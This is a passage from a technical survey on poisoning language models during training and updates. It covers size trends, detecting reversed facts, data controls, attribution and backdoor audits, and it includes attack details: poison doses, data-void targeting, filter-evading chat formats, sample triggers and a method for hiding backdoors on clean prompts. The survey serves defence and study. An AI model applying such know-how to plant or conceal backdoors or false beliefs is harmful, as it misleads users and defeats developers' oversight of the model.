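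According to Souly and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues (2024) also concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Souly and colleagues combine that finding with their own and expect larger models trained on more data to be increasingly vulnerable to backdoors. In their pre-training results alone, the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays roughly constant. Their prediction depends on whether the fine-tuning results, which come from a fixed amount of data, also apply when the corpus grows with the model.

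### False facts in larger models

Experiments that teach models false facts do not show the same pattern. Churina and colleagues updated four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When 10% or 50% of the training data was false, the rate of planted answers differed between sizes by no more than six percentage points. At the highest shares of false data, the rate was above 55% in all four models and peaked at about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The test had 52 questions, so the difference between 55% and 64% is about five answers. These results are consistent with either a slight increase with size or no trend.

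The learning rate may also affect the comparison. The standard rate in these experiments was 0.0001, but developers often train larger models at lower rates. Halder and colleagues, for example, trained their largest model at about half the rate they used for their smallest. At 0.0001, a large model may therefore change more than it would in a normal update.

Churina and colleagues report that the poison takes effect in different layers in models of different sizes. They switched off individual attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens, and measured how ΔLL changed. The most influential heads were in the late layers of the 3-billion-parameter model, but in the smallest model some were in the first layer. Copying a hidden state from a healthier checkpoint raised ΔLL by up to 4.3 on average in the larger model and 2.0 in the smaller one.

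The group infers that larger models hold false beliefs in fewer places and are harder to repair once a belief has formed. They base the second claim on the correlation between an answer's original score and its gain from patching, which was −0.74 in the larger model and −0.58 in the smaller. This correlation may be only the arithmetic effect described earlier. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and the larger model gained more from patching on average. Nor does the correlation measure how hard either model would be to correct through further training.

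In Tian and Rizoiu's capital game, larger models were more robust in absolute terms but not in relative terms. After 1,000 false statements per country, false picks rose by 14.4 percentage points in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 4.0 points at 1.5 billion and 3.1 points at 3 billion. The controls of the larger models also made far fewer such errors, and false picks roughly tripled relative to the controls at all three sizes. Greater size also did not stop the models from preferring the false capital, which all three did on nearly every direct question.

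The type of model may matter more than its size. In the same game, accuracy fell by 26.4 points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, much more than in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues found that planted errors damaged smaller models more, whereas Wan and colleagues found that their trigger affected larger models more.

| Study | Poison | Parameters | Held fixed | Trend with size |
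|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish backdoor in a first run | 0.6–13 billion | Number of poisoned documents | About the same effect |
| Halder and colleagues | Gibberish chats in a first run | 0.135–1.29 billion | Poison rate | General damage depends more steeply on the poison rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | False comparisons in a first run | 0.6–7 billion | Corpus and dose | No clear pattern |
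| Wan and colleagues | Backdoor in fine-tuning | 0.77–11 billion | Dataset and dose | Larger models more affected |
| Peng and colleagues | Wrong details in fine-tuning | Up to 70 billion | Number of poisoned samples | Smaller models more affected |
| Churina and colleagues | False facts in an update | 0.5–7 billion | False share | Small differences, no established trend |
| Tian and Rizoiu | False capitals in an update | 0.5–3 billion (Qwen2.5) | Number of false statements per country | Smaller rise in false picks, but similar relative to controls |

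### Beyond the tested sizes

The models tested were all much smaller than the largest language models. Souly and colleagues went up to 13 billion parameters. Churina and colleagues stopped at 7 billion and leave open whether their results hold for larger models. Tian and Rizoiu included a 48-billion-parameter model, but it belongs to a different family, so its result does not extend the Qwen2.5 comparison. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in a 70-billion-parameter assistant, which shows that size alone does not prevent such changes, but they used tens of thousands of documents per claim.

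Larger models could plausibly be either more or less vulnerable to poisoning. A larger model may learn a new claim, true or false, from fewer documents. But it may also assign a higher probability to true claims before an update, because its first training run used more text. These two effects could cancel out for common facts but still leave obscure facts vulnerable to poisoning.

An experiment on updates could separate them by training several sizes from one model family on the same new text, with a learning rate suited to each size. Researchers would need to measure how strongly each model favors the true answer over the false one before the update, then vary the number of false documents and their share of the text independently. A matched control at every size would show how much of any difference comes from the poison rather than from larger and smaller models reacting differently to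 further training.

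## Measuring whether an update has damaged a model's facts

When a developer asks a model the same questions before and after an update, some answers will change. The cause may be real news, ordinary forgetting or falsehoods in the new text. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for distinguishing these causes in a real update, but the experiments with planted facts provide most of the methods it would need.

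### What benchmark averages miss

Developers usually check an update with broad benchmarks such as MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. If an attacker reversed 50 facts and MMLU contained one question about each, the score would fall by only 0.36 points. In Tian and Rizoiu's Spain experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the poisoned model and its control ran from −0.86 to +0.24 points, so a developer could easily overlook a 0.36-point loss. Most planted facts would not appear in the benchmark. The wrong details that Peng and colleagues planted, for example, barely moved the MMLU score.

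Scores for single subjects give more detail but are easy to misread. On Global Facts, the model lost 12 points after the false claim about Spain and 2 after the one about the spleen. On College Medicine, it lost 0.6 points after the Spain claim and 9.2 after the spleen claim. Each falsehood seems to have damaged the subjects closest to it, but these losses are relative to the original model, so true text on the same topics might have caused them too. Global Facts also has only 100 questions, and Abstract Algebra, which is unrelated to either claim, lost at least 10 points in both cases.

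### A procedure in five steps

1. Choose the facts. The developer combines a random sample of facts that should not have changed with facts on which the new text contradicts the old checkpoint. Churina and colleagues could follow the damage with only 52 facts, but they had planted those falsehoods themselves. Combining the two kinds of facts is an untested proposal.
2. Write several probes for each fact, in different wordings, with the true answer and a plausible wrong one. Tian and Rizoiu used five sentence openings per country. Churina and colleagues used ten formats, including fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Nobody has worked out how many wordings a real test needs.
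3. Score both checkpoints. For each probe, the developer computes ΔLL, the true answer's lead in log-probability, and also has the model write an answer freely. Both measures picked up planted facts in the experiments, but there is no established limit at which a falling lead should raise an alarm.
4. Train a control and score it in the same way. The matched controls of Tian and Rizoiu support this step. A developer who doesn't know which statements are false needs a substitute for them, and the substitutes described below are proposals.
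5. Investigate the facts that changed more than they did in the control. The developer checks them against sources outside the training data and looks for the documents in the update that make the new claim. Repeating part of the update without those documents would show whether they caused the change. Tian and Rizoiu swapped single statements in this way in small corpora, but no published experiment has done it in a large update.

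Testing each fact in several wordings matters because a model's answer can change with the wording. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, small models preferred the false capital in 18 cases after 500 false statements per country, but the preference held in all five wordings in only 10 of them. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes ordinary models also giving contradictory answers to paraphrased questions. A fact is a poor probe if the old checkpoint's answer already changes with the wording.

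Test results can also depend on the language of the question. Churina and colleagues questioned the poisoned models in English and Russian. Correct answers became rarer in both languages, but the English answers increasingly matched the planted ones, while more of the Russian answers were ambiguous. A developer who tests only in English could miss the clearest signs of a falsehood planted in Russian text.

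The choice of wrong answer also affects the result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), a study of AI agents that receive corrupted search results, uses three kinds: a real value that was once correct or is easy to confuse with the right one, the correct answer to a different question, and an invented value, such as 54543 in place of the year 1971. The first kind is the most useful for testing an update, because an attacker would plant something plausible, and almost any model would reject the year 54543 both before and after the update.

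Free-form answers are necessary because comparing a model's scores for a true and a false candidate can make a damaged fact look intact. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found written answers that stated the false fact even though the true candidate had the higher score. They never found the reverse. Software cannot reliably label the answers just by searching for a capital's name, since one answer can mention both cities. People can label them reliably. Two annotators who did not know which model had written each answer agreed on 656 of 660.

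### Finding a control for a real update

A developer testing an update can't build a matched control without knowing which statements to replace, but at least three other comparisons are possible. An update of the same length on older, trusted text would show how much forgetting to expect. Repeating the real update with the data in a different order would show which answers are unstable, although any poison would be in both runs. If the probes reveal a suspicious claim, repeating the update without the documents that make that claim would test their effect directly.

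Tian and Rizoiu trained a second truthful model with another random seed for a similar purpose, to find out how often two truthful models disagree. They then subtracted this disagreement from the changes in the poisoned model. They applied the method to picks in the capital game, and for probes it would be

excess = F(C₁, U) − ½[F(C₁, C₂) + F(C₂, C₁)].

Suppose that on 1.4% of 10,000 probes, a control model prefers the true answer and the updated model prefers the false one. Two control models also disagree with each other, on 1.1% of probes in one direction and 0.9% in the other, for an average of 1.0%. The updated model's excess is therefore 0.4 percentage points, or 40 probes. This suggests that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show which 40 of the 140 flips are responsible.

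The result also depends on which control the developer uses. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model's rate of false picks rose by 11.6 percentage points relative to one truthful control and by 9.8 relative to the other.

### Why random probes are not enough

Suppose a model has learned a million facts, and an update has corrupted 50 of them. If a developer tests n facts chosen at random, the chance of including at least one corrupted fact is about

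1 − (1 − n / 1,000,000)⁵⁰.

With 10,000 probes, this chance is 39.5%, and raising it to 95% takes about 58,000 probes. Even then, the developer has to recognise the corrupted fact among answers that changed for harmless reasons. The table assumes that 1% of the answers about sound facts change in this way, and all the figures are invented.

| Random probes | Chance of testing a corrupted fact | Corrupted facts tested, on average | Harmless flips |
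|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5 | 100 |
| 58,000 | 95% | 2.9 | 580 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 50 | 10,000 |

Each row has 200 false alarms for every corrupted fact. A larger random sample finds more corrupted facts but makes them no easier to tell apart from false alarms. If the developer counted only flips that appear in several wordings, and this reduced the harmless flips to 0.1%, there would still be 20 false alarms for every corrupted fact.

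Comparing total flips reveals only widespread damage. A control update would also produce about 100 flips in 10,000 probes, and two such counts typically differ by about 14 by chance. The total would therefore stand out clearly only if the update had corrupted roughly 3,000 of the million facts.

### Choosing probes from contradictions

A better approach is to start with the new text and look for claims that contradict the old checkpoint's answers, since these are more likely to reverse an answer than claims that agree with it. A probe can then compare the old answer with the new claim.

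*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published method, which sorts statements into familiar, novel and dissonant ones before a model is trained on them. A dissonant statement contradicts what the model has learned. The method runs each statement through the model and calculates how training on it would change the weights, without changing them. For each layer, it records simple statistics, such as averages and quartiles, of the network's internal values and of the calculated changes. A standard classifier trained on these statistics sorted 94.7% of statements correctly for a pre-trained GPT-2 small, and 99.5% when the model was first fine-tuned on the familiar facts.

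The result is promising, but the test was easy. GPT-2 small is an old model that has learned few facts, and the group found only 600 to use as familiar statements. All the statements were short and simple. The novel ones contained invented names, as in "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan", so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise odd names. News articles, by contrast, mostly make new claims about people and places that the model has already learned about.

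The test data also contained the three kinds of statement in similar numbers, whereas most claims in a real update probably contradict nothing. Suppose an update makes a million claims, of which 1,000 contradict the old checkpoint, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. It would flag about 50,900 claims, of which only 950 would be real contradictions. The classifier would still be useful as a first filter, because contradictions would make up 1.9% of the flagged claims, compared with 0.1% of all claims.

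The developer could then apply a slower check to the flagged claims. *ParamMute* (2025), a paper on models that answer from supplied documents, has a suitable labelling scheme. It compares a model's own answer with a passage and records no conflict, some conflict or high conflict. Human annotators agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.766, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and most disagreements concerned the middle category. *ParamMute* also recommends using language models to assign the labels, which would help with 50,000 claims to check.

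If the two filters left 2,000 facts, including 40 of the 50 corrupted ones, and the update had flipped all 40, the developer would find those 40 flips and about 20 harmless ones. With 10,000 random probes, the expected numbers were 0.5 corrupted facts and 100 harmless flips. This example leaves out the facts that really changed, which would also be among the 2,000.

The filters can find only claims that contradict something the old checkpoint had learned. A false claim about a new company or an obscure village would count as novel, because the model had no earlier answer. This method is therefore most likely to miss claims that fill a data void, and checking them takes evidence from outside the model.

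Another result from Clemente and colleagues supports keeping some random probes. They taught models 2,000 facts, and then either new facts that contradicted nothing or facts that contradicted earlier training. After ordinary fine-tuning on new facts without contradictions, GPT-2 small still answered about 93% of the original questions correctly. Even 10 to 100 contradictory facts reduced accuracy on unrelated questions to below 60%. If this also happens in real updates, random probes would reveal damage that probes about the contradictions would miss.

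Contradictory facts may not always damage a model's existing knowledge as much as Clemente and colleagues found. Tian and Rizoiu found that false content lowered MMLU scores almost no more than true content did. The facts that Clemente and colleagues tracked came from recent fine-tuning and may have been more fragile than knowledge from a long first training run. Under full fine-tuning, contradictory facts also took twice as many passes through the data to learn, so the longer training may explain part of the loss. It cannot explain all of it, because the damage also appeared with LoRA adapters trained at identical settings.

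### When the world really has changed

*Conflicts in Texts* names updated information as a common reason why a text contradicts what a model has learned. Probes built from contradictions will therefore include many facts that really have changed. If 500 of the 2,000 facts in the example had really changed, and the model had learned every change, those flips would be signs of a successful update.

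A developer cannot distinguish a correct update from a false one by comparing the two checkpoints alone, because learning the name of a new prime minister and learning a false capital involve the same kind of change to the model. To tell them apart, the developer needs a dated answer from a source that did not simply copy the claim. Counting the websites that repeat the claim is not enough, since a propaganda network can supply hundreds.

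One proposed way to test an update is to ask the model pairs of questions about the same fact at different dates. If a country changes its prime minister in 2026, the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" should change, but the answer to "Who was the prime minister in 2024?" should not. If both change, the update has damaged a true fact about the past, even though the new claim is correct. Clemente and colleagues make a related point about Pluto. People who learn that it is no longer a planet still remember that it used to count as one, and the group wants models to keep both facts with their dates.

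FreshQA, a question set whose maintainers revise the answers as the world changes, sorts facts by how quickly they change. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* uses 418 questions from the snapshot of 21 April 2026, of which 147 have answers that never change, 127 have slowly changing answers and 144 have fast-changing ones. If the model's answer to a never-changing question changes after an update, that is immediately suspicious. For the other questions, the developer has to compare the new answer with the answer key for the right date. However, the set is much too small to search for unknown poison. If 50 facts in a million were corrupted, 147 random questions would have only a 0.7% chance of including one of them.

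### Benchmarks for repeated updates

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published test of repeated updates, described in *TiC-LM*. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on Common Crawl text from May 2013, then updated them on 113 later releases, one at a time, up to July 2024. To track facts, they compared successive versions of Wikipedia and separated passages that had changed from those that had not. They scored the models by their perplexity on proper nouns, since names carry much of an article's factual content. They compared the updated models with one trained from scratch on text from all the months together.

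When the 3-billion-parameter model learned only from new text, its perplexity on older web pages was on average about 8.5% higher than the reference's. On names in unchanged Wikipedia passages from earlier months, it was 2.6% higher. In the best-balanced version, half of each update came from older months and the peak learning rate fell with each update. In that version, the gap disappeared for web pages and shrank to 0.7% for unchanged Wikipedia. The benchmark can therefore show whether a training recipe causes general forgetting and whether the model learns new names.

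Average log-perplexity on proper nouns is not suited to finding a few false facts. Suppose the test covers a million tokens of proper nouns, and poisoning reduces the probability of 50 of them from 0.6 to 0.1. The average would rise by about 0.00009, while repeated runs of the same method on these Wikipedia tests typically varied by about 0.001. Li and colleagues also tried measuring accuracy instead, but the signal was too weak relative to the noise.

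The reference model learned from the same web archive as the updated models, so a falsehood in the archive could have affected both, and the comparison might then show no damage. A model's score on Wikipedia text from a given month often peaked years after it had trained on the web pages from that month, which makes it harder to trace a changed answer to one update.

*Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) cites FreshQA among several benchmarks that collect real changes in knowledge, and describes earlier misinformation research that creates artificial conflicts by swapping names. A test that distinguishes real changes from corruption would need both kinds of change in the same update. Li and colleagues have released their code, so researchers could add false claims to one monthly release and then track individual facts across checkpoints. They would need to compare the true answer with false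 alternatives for each fact, because perplexity on the true name alone does not show whether the model now prefers a particular falsehood.

### When counting flips is not enough

Some questions have no agreed answer. For example, whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer depends on how they are measured. If a model changes its answer to such a question after an update, that does not mean it has lost a fact, but a large shift towards one answer may show that one-sided text dominated the update. The developer can record the probabilities of both answers and separately ask the model what each side claims. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) tracked two versions of a fact in this way, after continued pre-training on biographies that disagreed about one detail, such as the university a person attended. The researchers chose answers with different first tokens so that they could tell the two versions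 apart at every layer.

For undisputed facts, how far the true answer's lead falls often matters more than whether it turns negative. In Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model, the facts that still passed the test at 500 false statements kept a lead of only 0.15 for the true capital, while those that failed had dropped from 16.4 to −0.30. The damage was almost the same in both groups, but a count of flips would include only the facts that failed. A developer could flag every fact whose lead falls further than it does for 99% of facts in the control. The 99% threshold is arbitrary, and a lower one would produce more false alarms.

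A shrinking lead still does not predict which decisions will go wrong. When Tian and Rizoiu compared countries within the same model, the correlation between the false capital's lead and the change in game decisions ranged from −0.63 to +0.77, depending on the run. The results also depended heavily on the form of the question. After 1,000 false statements per country, the smallest model chose the false capital in 94.5% of direct choices between eight cities, but in only about a fifth of games. In another experiment, truthfully trained Llama and Gemma models answered every direct question correctly but failed most decisions between options A and B. If an application depends on a fact, the developer should therefore test the decisions that rely on it, again with a control.

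The hardest falsehoods to find are those nobody has written a probe for. The bushfire experiment suggests that open-ended requests can reveal some of them. Only 2 of its 12 prompts mentioned arson or deliberate lighting, yet the other 10 produced 13 of the 15 false claims about arson arrests. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim most often. It appeared in 7 of 9 briefings from models trained on the false posts, and in none from the control models.

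A developer could have the checkpoints from before and after the update write briefings on the main topics of the new text, then extract the claims and compare them. Someone would still have to choose the topics and check the differences. The labels used for checking should be specific. Two annotators agreed on all 240 bushfire answers when labelling whether the text claimed arson arrests, but on only 126 when labelling whether it properly answered the question.

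### Looking inside the model

Churina and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's internal states, because a change in belief might appear there before it causes wrong answers. The simplest version takes little compute. Scoring 10,000 facts in five wordings, with two answers each and 50 tokens for each prompt and answer together, takes 5 million tokens per checkpoint, or 0.005% of an update of 100 billion tokens. The logit lens, which reads a provisional answer from each layer, can use the same run of the model and adds very little computation.

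Other internal methods need more computation. The statistics of Clemente and colleagues include gradients, so processing each statement takes about three times as much compute as scoring it. Activation patching needs a separate run for every layer it tests. A full control update takes far more compute than any of these tests, since it can double the compute needed for training.

The evidence for an earlier warning from internal signals is weak. Churina and colleagues did not measure how far in advance such a signal would appear, and if anything, their layer averages changed later in the middle layers than at the output. With only false text, the average at layer 24 was still slightly positive (+0.03) when the average at the final layer had already fallen to −4.8. The middle layers had turned negative only by the end of training, with averages between −0.4 and −0.6. The small values in the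 middle layers could also be noise, since the test used 52 very different questions.

There is also no single layer to monitor. The preference for "okapi" over "zebra" appeared as early as layer 9, far earlier than the switch from the cheetah to the tiger. Clemente and colleagues also found that the model's output probabilities alone could be used to recognise contradictory statements about as accurately as the internal statistics.

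Internal probes should be compared with ΔLL, an output measure that can fall long before an answer flips. A probe that only gives a warning before the first wrong answer may therefore offer no advantage over ΔLL. To compare the two methods, researchers could save checkpoints every few dozen steps during a poisoned update and a control update, set each method's alarm threshold to produce the same number of false alarms in the control, and record which method detects the planted facts first. Until someone has done this, tracking ΔLL over several wordings is the better-supported choice, and internal probes are more useful for studying a change that output tests have already found.

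## Controls on the data and on the release of an update

### Before training

Most later controls depend on a record of where and when the developer collected each page, although the record itself removes no poison. A developer who learns that a website belongs to a propaganda network can use this record to find every page taken from it and every update that used those pages. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 94 papers, lists the tracing of data to its origin and secure model updates among the field's open research directions.

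The record should include a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Comparing hashes catches split-view poisoning, in which a page changes after somebody has listed it. It misses a page that was false from the start, and it flags a harmless page whose owner has corrected a typo. When a developer recrawls trusted sites to find new text, a changed hash is only a reason to check the page more closely.

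Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating new user-submitted text as higher risk. They also suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They did not measure how well these measures work. Removing all comments would block the route they studied but would not affect false articles on an attacker's own site.

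A delay between collection and training gives other people time to notice a falsehood. If a developer used only versions of Wikipedia articles that had stayed up for a week, editors would already have reverted most of the vandalism they ever find. New propaganda sites can take much longer to appear on blocklists, but delaying all data by months would defeat the purpose of an update, so a developer could reserve long delays for unfamiliar sites.

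Limiting the number of pages from each site also helps only partly. Common Crawl held roughly 40,000 pages of the English-language Pravda site in late 2025. A limit of 1,000 pages per site would remove 97.5% of them, but a network of a hundred sites could still contribute 100,000 pages. The limit would not stop a backdoor that needs 250 documents, and if a false claim fills a data void, nearly 100% of the remaining text about it would still be false.

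Software that looks for near-duplicates often divides the number of short word sequences two texts share by the number of distinct sequences across both. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) removed near-duplicates from a dataset using a threshold of 0.85 on this measure. Two texts with 100 sequences each would have to share 92 to reach it, so a thoroughly reworded article would stay in the dataset. To find coordinated text, a developer would need to group pages by the claims they make and look for many sites that publish the same claim within days, but this could also flag genuine news agency reports, which spread in the same way.

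A filter could also look for the labels that mark the imitation chats in many published attacks, but it would miss two other formats that worked about as well in tests by Graf and colleagues. They pre-trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over another, such as Citroen over Renault. They wrote this text as chats, as questions and answers marked "Q" and "A", or without any labels. At a poison rate of 0.1%, each format raised the base models' preference for the planted company by 17 to 21 percentage points.

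Screening claims against a trusted reference comes closest to checking whether they are true. Alber and colleagues' medical screen checks a model's answers this way, and a developer could check training documents the same way. To avoid losing real news, the developer could hold back claims that contradict the reference until an independent source confirms them. A false claim on a subject the reference does not cover would still get through.

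### Tracing a changed answer to its documents

Frequent checkpoints narrow the search for the cause of a changed answer. If a developer saves one after every billion tokens of a 100-billion-token update, only 1% of the text falls between two neighbouring checkpoints. For a 15-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight, the 100 checkpoints take up about 3 terabytes. The true answer's lead can shrink long before the answer changes, so the developer should examine all the text the model trained on while ΔLL was falling.

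Training-data attribution then estimates which documents contributed to an answer. The influence function described earlier needs the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this calculation intractable at its scale and instead retrieves training text whose internal representation resembles that of the answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed an approximation called TrackStar and ran it on an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire corpus of 160 billion tokens:

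1. For each training passage, compute the gradient of the loss, which describes how training on the passage would shift the weights.
2. Scale down the components that are usually large, and compress the result to 65,536 numbers.
3. Reduce the components that all questions of the same kind have in common, and rescale every result to the same overall size so that long passages have no advantage.
4. Process the question and its answer in the same way, and rank the passages by how closely their numbers match.

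The stored numbers take up 87 terabytes. TrackStar placed a passage that supported the correct answer among its top ten for 51.5% of 5,415 facts. BM25, an ordinary word search, did so for 84.5%. But TrackStar's passages affected the model more. One further training step on such a passage raised the answer's probability by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for passages from BM25.

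The training passages that attribution ranks as most influential often do not state the fact in question. When one model correctly named the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top-ranked passage was about a professor with the same first name. A developer who suspects a particular false claim should probably first search the training data for its wording, then use attribution to find less obvious contributors.

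A wrong answer also does not prove that the corpus contained a false statement. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 1,592 wrong answers and found supporting passages among the top ten results for 28.5%. Many of these answers were also correct, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the answer key had "comedian". Most of the other passages matched the question only partly, which suggests that the model was guessing. The researchers had not planted any falsehoods, so this test does not measure how often TrackStar would find poison.

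Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked attribution against models trained without the relevant text. They trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that linked the two parts of certain facts, such as Paris and France. At most 35% of each attribution method's top ten sentences mentioned both parts. They also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where only 30–55% of cases had a document supporting the fact among the top 500.

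Removing the sentences lowered accuracy surprisingly little. In the Wikipedia models, it fell from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough supporting text. A model can guess some true facts from related text. A planted falsehood usually has less related text to support it, so removing the documents that state it might work better, but the developer would have to retrain the model to find out.

The setup in *DataDignity* is closer to an actual update. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier continued the pre-training of nine finished assistants, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and altered versions of them. Some of the altered articles kept the topic and wording but lacked the facts needed for the test questions. Averaged over plain and disguised questions, the best text search placed a correct source in the top ten for 37.3% of answers. A ranking model that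 they trained on part of the collection did so for 52.2%. In an update of 100 billion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, the ranking model would have to find the source among 100 million documents. Even a correct match shows only that a document supports the answer, and the language model may have learned the claim elsewhere.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) can search trillions of training tokens for text that a model repeats word for word. A paraphrased falsehood would be harder to find this way.

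Attribution can also rank documents before anyone suspects a particular claim. In the summarisation models of Thota and Nilizadeh, 87–89% of the poisoned examples were in the top fifth by influence. *f-INE* (2025) reports more than 60% for instructions biased against Joe Biden, compared with 44% for an older method and 20% expected by chance. Both experiments used fine-tuning data. In an update with 100 million documents, the top fifth would still contain 20 million.

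Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that a high influence score does not prove that deleting a document will help. They describe how Coalson and colleagues tried to remove toxic language from a 160-million-parameter model. Leaving out the most influential tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Penalising short toxic passages within the documents cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. By analogy, a developer who finds a poisoned comment under a sound article might do better to remove only the comment. Matlin and colleagues also note that a map of influential sources would help an attacker decide where to plant text.

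### Testing the finished model for backdoors

A developer who has no suspicious answer to trace has to search the finished model for unknown triggers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such searches work. The researchers fine-tuned six open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to produce about 800 backdoored versions, and trained matched controls without the poisoned examples. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training examples in most cases, and 1% or 5% in the rest. The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", youth slang and references to Joe Biden.

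The table gives the range across the six models, using the strongest backdoor of each kind for each model.

| Planted behaviour | Success with the trigger | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Labels harmful requests as safe | 15–100% | 0–14% |
| Writes in a strongly negative tone | 5–85% | 1–3% |
| Writes negatively about one named person | 55–100% | 0–3% |

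The simulated auditor knew which behaviour to look for and had the model's weights, but not the training data, the trigger or a clean version of the model. The simplest search worked best. It inserted each candidate token into about 150 prompts and counted how often the planted behaviour appeared. The candidates were the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

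A real auditor would probably do worse, because the researchers included the trigger among the candidates and inserted it in the same position as in training. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random selection of 24,000 would include any particular token only 19% of the time and would never include a phrase of several tokens. Ranking the trigger first also meant little in some tests. In a Qwen3 model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. The abstract's claim that the search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is therefore too strong.

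Three other methods adjusted a string step by step to make the planted behaviour more likely. They never found a trigger and instead found jailbreaks, strings that overcome a model's refusals without any backdoor. To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed towards refusal or another behaviour, a quantity they call B. They then computed

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x and ρ = σ₁(with the candidate) / σ₁(without it),

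where θ stands for the weights, x for the input and σ₁ for the largest singular value of M. M describes how a change in the input alters the influence of the weights on B. Real triggers lowered ρ more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most false hits and nearly no real triggers. Elsewhere the paper sets the limit for ρ at 0.70, so the cut-off needs a test on new models.

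Average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the controls. The TruthfulQA score alone shifted by up to 10%, falling in models that answered harmful requests and rising in those trained to be negative. Hughes and colleagues recommend using TruthfulQA as a warning sign. But Churina and colleagues found almost no change on TruthfulQA after planting false facts, so a normal score does not show that an update is free of poisoned data.

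Pruning the network was an unreliable remedy. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of the attack on refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their MMLU score. Pruning at 90% raised the rate of the negative tone from 46% to 61–81% and lowered MMLU scores to chance. Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors by keeping the model's behaviour on clean prompts close to the original's. This worked for the negative tone in some smaller models but mostly failed for refusals. The technique requires control over the training procedure, so an outsider who only plants web text could not use it.

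The attack on Elon Musk comes closest to a falsehood with no trigger, because any question about him activates it. A token search would miss it unless the auditor already suspected that he was the target. None of the models learned its behaviour through continual pre-training, and the benchmark has no test for planted false facts.

Unlike this simulated auditor, the developer of an update can compare the updated model with the checkpoint from before the update. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies such comparisons to backdoor detection.

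### Release or return to the earlier checkpoint

A developer should test both the base model and the assistant made from it. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models of Graf and colleagues, poisoned chats raised the preference for the planted company by 19.0 percentage points in the base model but by only 2.6 after clean SFT. Testing only the assistant could therefore miss contamination that a different round of post-training might leave in place. Testing only the base model would miss the backdoors in command-writing agents described earlier, which appeared only after SFT.

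The developer also has to decide in advance which results will stop a release. Matlin and colleagues argue that when a developer changes the training data, a gain on one measure should not offset an unacceptable loss on another. The same rule suits a release decision, because the average can improve even when a fact has been reversed. For a critical fact, such as the maximum dose of a drug, one confirmed reversal could be enough to stop the release. For random probes, the limit on flips has to allow for those that also occur in a control update. The right limit depends on how the harm from wrong answers compares with the harm from a delay.

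If an update fails, the developer can keep using the earlier checkpoint. If a first training run is poisoned, the developer has no earlier finished model to return to, and if the poison was scattered through the corpus, the checkpoints saved during the run may have learned some of it too. The developer then has to repeat the run or try to repair the model through correction or unlearning.

Returning to the earlier checkpoint also discards everything true that the model learned in the update. The developer can recover those facts by repeating the update without the suspicious documents, if the data and the records of its sources still exist. For the NVIDIA model of Parmar and colleagues, a repeated update of 300 billion tokens would be less than 4% of the size of the first run, which used 8 trillion. The developer would then have to repeat post-training as well. Until the new model is ready,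 a search tool could supply recent facts, but it might find the same false pages.

Poison from earlier updates stays in the model. Suppose a developer has run twelve monthly updates and discovers that a falsehood entered in the fourth. The checkpoint after the eleventh update would still contain it, so the developer would have to return to the checkpoint after the third and repeat the other nine updates. At 100 billion tokens each, that is 900 billion tokens of training. The false pages may also still be online, and the next crawl can bring them back unless the developer excludes them.

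### Official guidance and public disclosure

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes between poisoning that degrades a model in general, poisoning that changes selected answers, and backdoors. Planting text that names the wrong capital for a country would count as an attack on selected answers.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 15 will require measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which it treats as an attempt to manipulate training data. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its use, such as screening job applicants, so a general-purpose language model does not qualify merely by answering factual questions.

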